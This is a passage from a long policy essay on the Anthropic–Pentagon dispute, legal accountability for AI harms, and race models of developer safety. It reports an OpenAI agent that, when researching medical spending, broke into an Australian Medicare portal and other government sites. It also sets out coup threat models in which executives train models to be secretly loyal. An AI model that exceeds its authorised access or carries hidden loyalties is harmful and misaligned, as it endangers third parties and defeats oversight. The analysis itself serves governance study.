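Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major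 cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request appeared to still be pending in early December.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction stops the wider ban. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had nearly finished switching its classified work to other suppliers. Some other parts of the government were moving closer to Anthropic. By 1 December, the company had made its cybersecurity model Mythos 5.2 available to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

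### Whether armed forces can rely on a tool with limits

Commanders plan around their equipment, so they need to know it will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for that permission.

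Clear limits are easier for the military to work with than vague ones. A commander who knows a missile's range can plan around it, and could plan around a ban on fully autonomous attacks in the same way. Vague limits require more interpretation. Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, points out that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. "Mass" surveillance and "autonomous" warfare need the same kind of interpretation. If the supplier has a say in those decisions, an unelected company makes part of the country's military policy.

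In practice, Anthropic had little power to interrupt the military's use of Claude. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who defended the company in an episode recorded on 25 March, notes that its contract did not allow it to cut the military off suddenly. It also couldn't switch off the military's copies. In an emergency, a commander could have used Claude anyway and let lawyers settle the dispute later. The armed forces had also relied on Claude for about two years under these limits, and then used it in a war.

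The appeals judges were also worried about future models. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". The government argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral judgements into a new model. Nobody can completely rule that out, but Lin pointed out that the military tests each new model before using it, and that other suppliers' models are just as opaque. The argument therefore also applies to OpenAI, unless officials have a particular reason to distrust Anthropic.

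Anthropic justified one of its limits mainly by reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This is a manufacturer's warning about its product, and concern for usability supports it, since an army has little use for a weapon that picks the wrong targets. The Pentagon could test the claim, which would no longer hold if the models became good enough.

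The limit on surveillance had more to do with rights. Anthropic argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law might allow too much surveillance. More capable models would make this problem worse. But how much surveillance to permit is a political question, and a software company has no special authority to answer it.

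Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. If that is true, limits on those uses would have restricted the military little, and the two sides were fighting mostly over a precedent. The Pentagon had some reason to care about it, because the next supplier might demand more limits.

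By November Michael was describing much wider restrictions. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Lin mentions only two limits that the company refused to drop, so Michael may have meant its earlier terms.

### Buying from another supplier

A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually go elsewhere. Wiblin says most people agree that the Pentagon could fairly have ended the contract, and he accepts that Luckey's concern might be a good reason to do so. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch. Hegseth had said he had many other suppliers, and Lin's March injunction left him free to use them.

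Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Much of the case for Anthropic rests on that difference, because a customer that ends a contract doesn't normally forbid others from doing business with the company.

The Pentagon replied that cancelling its own contract would not remove Claude from products it buys from other contractors. This is a real problem, since a targeting program might contain a model whose terms forbid some kinds of targeting. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already appear to deal with risky subcontractors, and that the record contained no explanation of why they would fail here. The department could also tell contractors which terms it would accept in the products it buys.

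Buying elsewhere helps the Pentagon only if other suppliers offer different terms. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for barring two uses but accepted three prohibitions from OpenAI. The contracts' wording may matter, however. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

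### Andreessen's charge and Wiblin's answer

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic's defenders of hypocrisy. He wrote that every person who had favoured government control of AI "is now opposed to government control of AI". Wiblin was an obvious target because he had spent years calling for more public oversight of frontier developers.

Wiblin answers that the charge reduces many separate questions to whether the government should have more control or less, when people also care what the government does with its control. He imagines someone who supports a law that lets a city's fire chief close streets for public safety. If the chief starts closing streets at random and demanding bribes, that person can object without being a hypocrite. Requiring safety tests of frontier models and pressing a company to permit mass surveillance are both "government control", but someone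 can easily support the first and oppose the second.

Wiblin also admits to a tension between a good procedure and a bad result. Someone who thinks cities should decide what gets built may then watch a mayor block all new housing. That person has to weigh the two, and Wiblin sees nothing dishonest in doing so.

His answer refutes the charge of hypocrisy, but Andreessen could make a stronger criticism. People who want the state to have strong powers over AI should expect officials they distrust to use them eventually. If the Pentagon's conduct surprised them, they probably hadn't thought enough about who would hold those powers. Some of their opponents want government kept out of AI but cheered Trump's order, and they have to explain why this intervention was acceptable.

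Wiblin also replies to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson thought Anthropic was naive because no government would let a private company build something comparable to nuclear weapons and set conditions on its use. Wiblin says Thompson may be right about how powerful governments behave, but that this doesn't justify the behaviour. He adds that a government afraid of private companies having such power would restrain the whole industry, not just one company.

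The other criticism, from Luckey, is that Anthropic's limits are undemocratic. Wiblin responds with a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. But a poll doesn't give a company authority over the armed forces. His better point is that democracies let people refuse to work on projects they object to, and that authoritarian states crush those who refuse.

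### Laws passed by Congress and orders from officials

In Wiblin's example, the fire chief abuses a power that a law created for a particular purpose. Such a law applies to everyone in the same position. Legislators debate it in public, and companies can read it before they sign a contract. Trump's order named one company, appeared on social media, and came three days before the memo that explained the government's reasons. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, the order was an extraordinary intervention, because officials acted on a harm that had not happened and bypassed normal lawmaking. Someone who wants Congress to require tests of every frontier model can oppose the order without contradiction.

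But legislation doesn't always prevent arbitrary orders. The Pentagon still excludes Anthropic under a law Congress passed in 2018, and the appeals court found that Hegseth had stayed within it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials may now be able to use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs, although they have traditionally used it against hostile or compromised suppliers. Anyone drafting a power to block models could learn from the wording, because "any person" gave Hegseth more discretion than "adversary" did.

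Congress could also settle the dispute. "All lawful uses" covers whatever the law does not forbid. If Congress banned fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance with AI, Anthropic would no longer need its own limits on them. If Congress expressly allowed them, Anthropic could still decline to sell, but it could no longer argue that the law had merely failed to keep up with AI. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

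### A working system with two claimants

The military had control of Claude and was allowed to use it until Trump's order. The Pentagon ran its own copies and could direct and stop them without Anthropic's help. Anthropic claimed a say over two uses, but the Pentagon insisted on its right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

The two sides often argued about different kinds of veto. A limit in a contract leaves the customer in physical control, so the customer can break it and risk a lawsuit. If the limit is instead trained into the model, it takes effect without a lawsuit, and the customer may not discover it until the model refuses. Anthropic insisted on limits in the contract. The Pentagon first objected to those, but in court it relied heavily on the fear of limits hidden in the model.

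The Pentagon can escape a contractual limit by changing suppliers, but it needs better tests to find limits hidden in a model. It would need those tests even if the government nationalised the laboratory, because its commanders would still depend on engineers who had trained a model that nobody fully understands.

Some customers might even want a supplier to have a veto. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary could welcome contractual limits because they would restrain a less scrupulous successor. The limits would make Claude less useful to that successor but would benefit the people he wanted to spy on.

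## Who answers for harm under private and state control

The people a contractual limit protects usually can't enforce it. If the military had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude to watch Americans, probably only Anthropic could have sued over the contract, and the people being watched might never have known. Anyone an AI system harms needs some other way to hold its operator to account.

An operator is accountable if other people can make it explain what happened, penalize it, and order it to change. One of these can happen without the others, as when a company pays a settlement without explaining anything, or a minister explains a failure but the system that caused it keeps running.

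| | Company's system | Government's system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand an explanation | Courts, and regulators where a disclosure law applies | Legislatures, courts, official inspectors, and journalists who use freedom-of-information laws |
| Who can impose a penalty | Courts and regulators, and customers who leave | Voters, and courts where the government consents to lawsuits |
| Who can order a change | Courts, and any agency with a power to block | Ministers or the president, the legislature, and courts |

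### Suing a developer

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. A well-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

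*B* < *P* × *L*

If a precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the size of the reduction. In the earlier example, a release has a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion loss, and $1 billion of safety work would halve that chance. The work would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion (0.005 × $2 trillion), so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. In principle, negligence law therefore corrects the gap between what a careless release costs the developer and what it costs everyone else.

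In practice, the limit on a company's assets and the difficulty of proof weaken the correction. With these numbers, the two together make skipping the safety work profitable, though neither would alone. If the developer is worth $300 billion, the work saves it only 0.005 × $300 billion, or $1.5 billion, in expected damages, which is still more than the work costs. If victims would also have only an even chance of proving their case, the saving falls to $750 million, which is less than the work costs.

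Proof is hard because most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. A court can order a company to hand them over, but only after the victim has worked out whom to sue. Even that can be difficult, as Transluce found with the Canadian government website. If a criminal used the model, the developer will blame the criminal. If the model has open weights, the developer may have no logs of its use.

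Product liability can spare the victim from proving carelessness, because it depends on whether the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. But for design defects, many American courts require evidence that a safer design was available at reasonable cost, so the two sides still argue about much of what they would in a negligence case. Nobody can identify the faulty part of a model with trillions of parameters, though a victim might cite a rival's better-behaved model as evidence that a safer design was available.

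Courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide, to the extent that they concerned the design of its app. Such claims normally cover injuries and damaged property, so an organisation that spent a month cleaning up after an AI intrusion but lost only staff time might have to rely on some other law.

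Several companies may have contributed to the same harm. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) distinguish seven stages at which lawmakers could intervene, from chip designers to end users, and advise lawmakers to find whoever is best placed to prevent the particular harm. When an agent breaks into a stranger's computers during its developer's own test, that is plainly the developer. The answer is less obvious when the agent is a customer's, because the customer may have set it up badly.

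Congress could require AI developers to carry insurance for harm that exceeds their assets. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required insurance for nuclear power but also capped the industry's liability, so the public still bears any losses above the cap.

### Disclosure and audit laws

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Only a few concern the safety of frontier models.

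California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

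New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In the White House accord, the companies also promise to use outside auditors, but no law requires them to do so.

These laws mostly help people get an explanation. The fines are small for companies that spend billions on computing, and none of the three laws gives officials a general power to make a developer change a model. Still, the laws could make lawsuits easier to win. A developer that has published its safety procedures will struggle to argue that following them was unreasonable, and an incident report could show the victim whom to sue. But California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so the victim may never see the document that would help most.

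An auditor can check whether the developer is looking for break-ins at all, though annual visits are too infrequent to catch one while it matters. To do this, the auditor needs access to more than the company's safety policy, which only describes what the company intends to do.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian health database shows how these mechanisms work when a company's system harms someone who never bought it. The dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which describes almost 100 pages of government emails and messages.

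| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
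| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises to a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another government health body and failed. It then found that it could make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

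Australia got an explanation, mostly from OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at the October hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that he also said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical contacts. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours.

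The early account was also incomplete. When the government announced the breach in late September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' visits to three other websites appeared "entirely normal". By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites.

No court or regulator had imposed a penalty by the time of the hearing. The government was considering whether the hack broke Australian law, but a lawsuit could have claimed little because the damage was so small. The hack revealed the danger that an agent would break into a government server to answer a question about statistics, but damages compensate only for harm that has occurred. The main consequence for OpenAI was embarrassment, which it limited by keeping its chief executive away from the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite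 at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Sam Altman declined to appear and that his attendance would have drawn far more coverage.

OpenAI changed its behaviour, though nobody ordered it to. It now watches training runs in real time and says it will notify victims before it fully understands an incident. It told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. It is also searching about 50 petabytes of old data for other incidents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. Publicity probably prompted some of these changes, and a less famous victim might not have attracted it.

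American state law would have helped less than its deadlines suggest. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Counting from that date, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. But California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that exposed file names probably would not count. A deadline that starts on discovery also would not have shortened the roughly eight weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting rules, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Those rules would need a broader definition of an incident than California's to cover this breach.

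The Australian government was not eager to disclose the breach either. Its staff worried that OpenAI might announce it first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to say nothing publicly without mutual agreement. The messages showing this are public because a senator asked for them and the responsible minister tabled them in Parliament.

### Suing a government

If an American government laboratory had been running the agent, the victim would first face sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue a government only where it consents. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people seek damages for the negligence of federal employees roughly as they could from a private employer.

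The government's consent to be sued has many exceptions. It excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so Australia could not have used it. It also excludes punitive damages and liability without fault, which rules out some product claims. It covers the conduct of employees, which an AI agent is not, so a victim would have to find a person who trained or supervised the agent carelessly.

The discretionary-function exception is the largest obstacle to suing the government. It protects decisions in which officials exercise judgement about policy, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Courts first ask whether a rule required a specific course of action. If not, they ask whether the decision was of a kind that involves social, economic or political considerations.

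Two Supreme Court cases show the effect. In 1947, fertiliser that the government had produced for export exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Court rejected the victims' claims in 1953 because officials had made the relevant decisions as part of planning the programme. Congress later voted to compensate them. In 1988, the Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that had given their child the disease. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the required test data, and officials had no discretion to ignore that requirement.

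The same distinction would matter a great deal to a national AI project. A decision to train a model quickly because China was catching up would almost certainly count as policy. If Congress had required certain tests before each training run and officials skipped one, a victim would have a much better case. The features that Hastings-Woodhouse wants for a centralised project would help victims more as binding rules than as guidance, though officials would have an obvious reason to prefer guidance.

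Secrecy can defeat even a strong legal claim. In 1948 a military aircraft crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued, but the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal. About half a century later, a victim's daughter found the declassified report, which described maintenance failures and contained no obvious military secrets. A guarded AI laboratory of the kind Aschenbrenner expects could withhold far more information.

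Contractors may share some of this protection. Since 1988, companies have had a defence against claims about the design of military equipment they build to reasonably precise specifications approved by the government. A joint venture between AI companies and the Pentagon could leave an injured person unable to recover damages from either partner.

One advantage of the government as a defendant is that it can pay when it consents to a claim or loses a case, even for a trillion-dollar disaster that would bankrupt a company. Congress can also compensate people who had no legal claim.

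### Elections, inquiries and courts

People who distrust lawsuits against governments can point to political remedies. Services Australia, the agency that OpenAI's agent hacked, had already faced all of them over robodebt. This automated scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, to average welfare recipients' yearly income, and it demanded repayment of debts that many of them did not owe.

The scheme was fully operating by 2016. In 2019 the government conceded in court that one of the debts was unlawful, and it later settled a class action. The opposition promised a royal commission and set one up after winning the 2022 election. The commission published a damning report in 2023. The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates* described the agency's next chief preparing for hours of questions from senators and promising to be "really open".

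Few companies have had to explain themselves as thoroughly as the Australian government did over robodebt. A royal commission can compel ministers to testify, while Altman could send a colleague to Sydney in his place. But the first admission took about three years and the full explanation took seven, and taxpayers paid the compensation. Elections are also a crude way to punish a mistake, because voters judge a government on everything it has done. These remedies worked on robodebt because hundreds of thousands of people had received letters demanding money and knew that something was wrong. People harmed by a classified system might have no such evidence.

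A person with a provable injury is usually better off if a private company caused it. The public has more power over a government's system than over a private one, but only if people know the system exists. A hybrid, in which the state owns part of a developer and keeps its work secret, could easily combine the weaknesses of both.

### How a few people could seize power

Elections, inquiries and court orders work because soldiers and officials obey them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. The systems they have in mind, which did not exist when they wrote, would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

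Even a dictator needs people to fight and administer for him, and those people can refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems trained to obey him personally would no longer need their consent. Aschenbrenner relies on officers to keep a government project in check by refusing illegal orders, but an army of AI systems would refuse them only if somebody had trained it to.

A company executive could take a less visible route by ordering the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next one it helped build, until the armed forces bought a model that had it. No human employee would need to know. An executive or official could also keep the most capable systems for himself and use their advice and hacking skills against opponents who had nothing comparable.

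Unlike loss of control, this danger requires a system that someone can control very well. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader who wrongly believed he controlled his systems might succeed at first and then lose power to them.

#### One project or several

A single national project would make such a seizure easier. No outside group would understand the technology well enough to audit it, and the project's own AI auditors might share the hidden loyalty. The government would have no rival company's models to check the project's models, so one compromised system could affect every agency that used it. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to let anyone else use its best work.

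A single project might still be more cautious and more secure, as its advocates argue. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* weighs these effects and concludes, very tentatively, that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power.

Several private companies are developing AI today, but there may not be several later. Davidson puts a 40 percent chance on better software alone bringing as much progress in the four months after AI can do all AI research as three years brought at recent rates. If that happens, a company with a four-month lead could be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was ahead of GPT-2, a much weaker model that OpenAI released about three years earlier. The argument therefore counts against any developer that gets far ahead, though a government project would start with more control over the state.

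#### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties. The auditors would need deep access. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine its training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Developers would also need security measures that restrain their own executives, such as requiring several people to approve access to a model that has no safeguards.

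In their view, governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Lawmakers from all major parties should know what the leading systems can do. Contracts should let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous uses, which is close to the arrangement Hegseth refused to accept from Anthropic.

They would avoid a single project unless other risks made it necessary. If a government started one anyway, they would prefer a partnership to full nationalisation and let several companies sell access to the models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would supervise the project, and the legislature might have to approve the appointment or removal of its leaders.

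The obvious weakness is that a leader intent on seizing power would try to remove the safeguards first. The three accept this, but answer that some safeguards take more than one person to remove, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. They don't say how many leaders would try. Their case is still a more serious objection to a single project than government inefficiency, because voters can replace the managers of a wasteful laboratory but may be unable to replace someone who controls an army that needs no soldiers.

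### Constitutional limits on licences and secrecy

Davidson and colleagues suggest outside approval of dangerous models as one safeguard. An American law requiring such approval would have to survive legal challenges, as would a law keeping dangerous research secret. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine both and conclude that licensing is much easier to defend than secrecy.

Either policy would need a new act of Congress. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. The Defense Production Act is a poor substitute for new legislation because it is meant to secure the supply of scarce goods. A licensing scheme would restrict a product, and model weights are hardly scarce when anyone who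 has them can copy them.

#### Licensing models

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and no Supreme Court ruling settles whether AI software is speech. In the 1990s, courts in California sided with an academic who wanted to publish his encryption program, reasoning that people in his field used code to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher infer that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. That distinction would help a licensing agency, because the agency would mostly be restricting the release of weights or access to a finished model.

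If a court did treat the licence as a restraint on speech, the scheme would need four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- prompt decisions;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The last of these fits badly with Amodei's thresholds, above which a developer would have to show that its safety measures were good enough. A developer could argue that this reverses the burden of proof the Constitution requires. The government's best reply is probably that it is regulating what models do rather than speech. If a court agreed that the rule was content-neutral and affected only the time, place or manner of speech, the four safeguards would not be necessary.

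Some safety rules can't be neutral in this way. Requiring a model to refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon regulates the content of its answers, so the government would have to show that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. It met a similar standard in 2010, when the Supreme Court let it bar a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think biological weapons would persuade judges more easily than loss of control, which may seem too abstract. The break-ins of 2026 give the government better evidence than it had when they wrote, though mostly of trespass rather than catastrophe.

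Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could deter parody and satire.

#### Classifying research

A ban on publishing research is harder to justify. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take that case to allow a ban only if publication threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

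The closest precedent for AI is nuclear physics. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works at a university and has never seen a government document. In 1979 a federal judge relied partly on this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

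The judge had evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does, but a government trying to suppress a paper on training methods would have to argue from harm that nobody has yet seen. Mark and Scher doubt that speculation would be enough. Enforcement would also be harder, because a reader of the bomb article still needed uranium or plutonium, while a reader of the paper might need only computers. Classification would keep outside researchers from checking what a government laboratory was doing.

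#### Speed and explanation

An agency that overcame these objections could still be too slow. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take up to 90 more. Getting permission to collect information from companies can take 208 days. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from many of these requirements.

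Skipping public comment would help the agency keep up with new models, but public comment also requires officials to give their reasons and answer critics. Without it, a developer or a member of the public who objected to a rule might get no explanation until someone sued. Congress could instead let urgent rules take effect at once and expire after a few months unless the agency had publicly defended them by then.

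## Whether competition makes developers less careful

A regulator's slowness matters more when the companies it oversees are in a hurry, as AI developers often say they are. How careless the hurry makes them depends on how much they gain by finishing first and how much time they save by skipping precautions.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this choice at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score wins, and its score is

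*c* − *s*.

Precautions therefore slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

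Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It has two options:

- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team.
- If it cuts its safety and wins, it succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is worth *s* − Δ.

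Overtaking pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e* without tempting its rival, but no further. Its safety is therefore

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The paper reaches the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50 percent. A leader whose lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity can take every precaution and still win.

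The formula assumes that the second team never takes a risk that would leave it worse off. If that team dropped all its precautions anyway, the leader could maintain a safety of only 0.2, even with an enmity of 0.4.

In the earlier example of private and social gain, the developer was careless because other people would bear most of the loss. Here each team cuts corners even though it counts a disaster as a total loss. With an enmity of 0.4, if both teams took every precaution, the leader's expected value would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the second team's from 0.3 to 0.6. But the leader can't be fully careful unless it trusts its rival not to overtake it.

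### More teams and more information

To see what happens on average, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
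| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. But more teams can make it safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. When µ, the importance of capability, is 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

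More information also tends to increase the danger, which surprised the three researchers. The race is always safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, because a leader has less reason to cut its precautions if it can't see that a rival is close. If it can see this, it has to cut them. Frontier developers publish test scores and sell their models to anyone, so they know a good deal about how they compare.

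This finding is a weak argument against disclosure laws, because those laws mostly cover precautions and accidents, while the model is about knowledge of capability. The model also includes no way for a team to show its rivals that it is being careful, and evidence of care may be the most useful thing a real developer could disclose.

The model also has no regulator. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested adding one. Suppose an agency refused any system with a safety below 0.5. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the second team could no longer go below 0.5, so the leader could use its lead to raise its own safety to 0.7 and still stay ahead. The chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 30 percent.

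This is a good argument for giving an agency the power to block, but the agency would have to measure safety, which Westover and Sheffield doubt anyone can do reliably. It would also need authority over every team in the race, including foreign ones.

### Firms that bear only part of the damage

Companies can also move too fast without racing anyone. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose industries decide when to adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might cause serious harm, while society learns more about the danger over time. They find that industries should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster, but that firms that don't bear all the damage fail to do this. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that these firms have a reason to adopt faster than is best for society,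 and that changing course is easier before many industries depend on the technology.

Suppose an industry would earn $10 billion by adopting a technology a year early. The technology has a 10 percent chance of having a flaw that would do $300 billion of damage once the industry relied on it. A year of small trials would reveal the flaw. Society should wait, because early adoption has an expected cost of $30 billion. But if the industry would pay for only a fifth of the damage, it expects to lose $6 billion and gain $10 billion, so it adopts the technology at once.

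Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. This can happen when the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. In the example, a faster-growing technology might still earn $10 billion in its first year but threaten $600 billion of damage later. A year of trials would cost the same as before but protect against twice as much damage.

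The argument for patience depends on learning about the danger before everyone relies on the technology. If a flaw appears only after millions of people use it, a year of small trials may reveal little. The argument also assumes that reversing adoption is difficult. A company that can switch off a faulty chatbot in an afternoon has less reason to wait than a bank that has rebuilt its payment system around one.

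Companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt too early because they don't pay for all the harm they cause, so merging them all would not prevent this. A monopolist that paid for a fifth of the damage would also adopt too early. Making companies pay for all the harm would help here, but not in the race that Armstrong and colleagues model, where the teams already suffer fully from a disaster. A government that wanted to fix both problems would need a way to charge for harm and a way to stop rivals from undercutting one another.

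### Whether rivals keep each other careful

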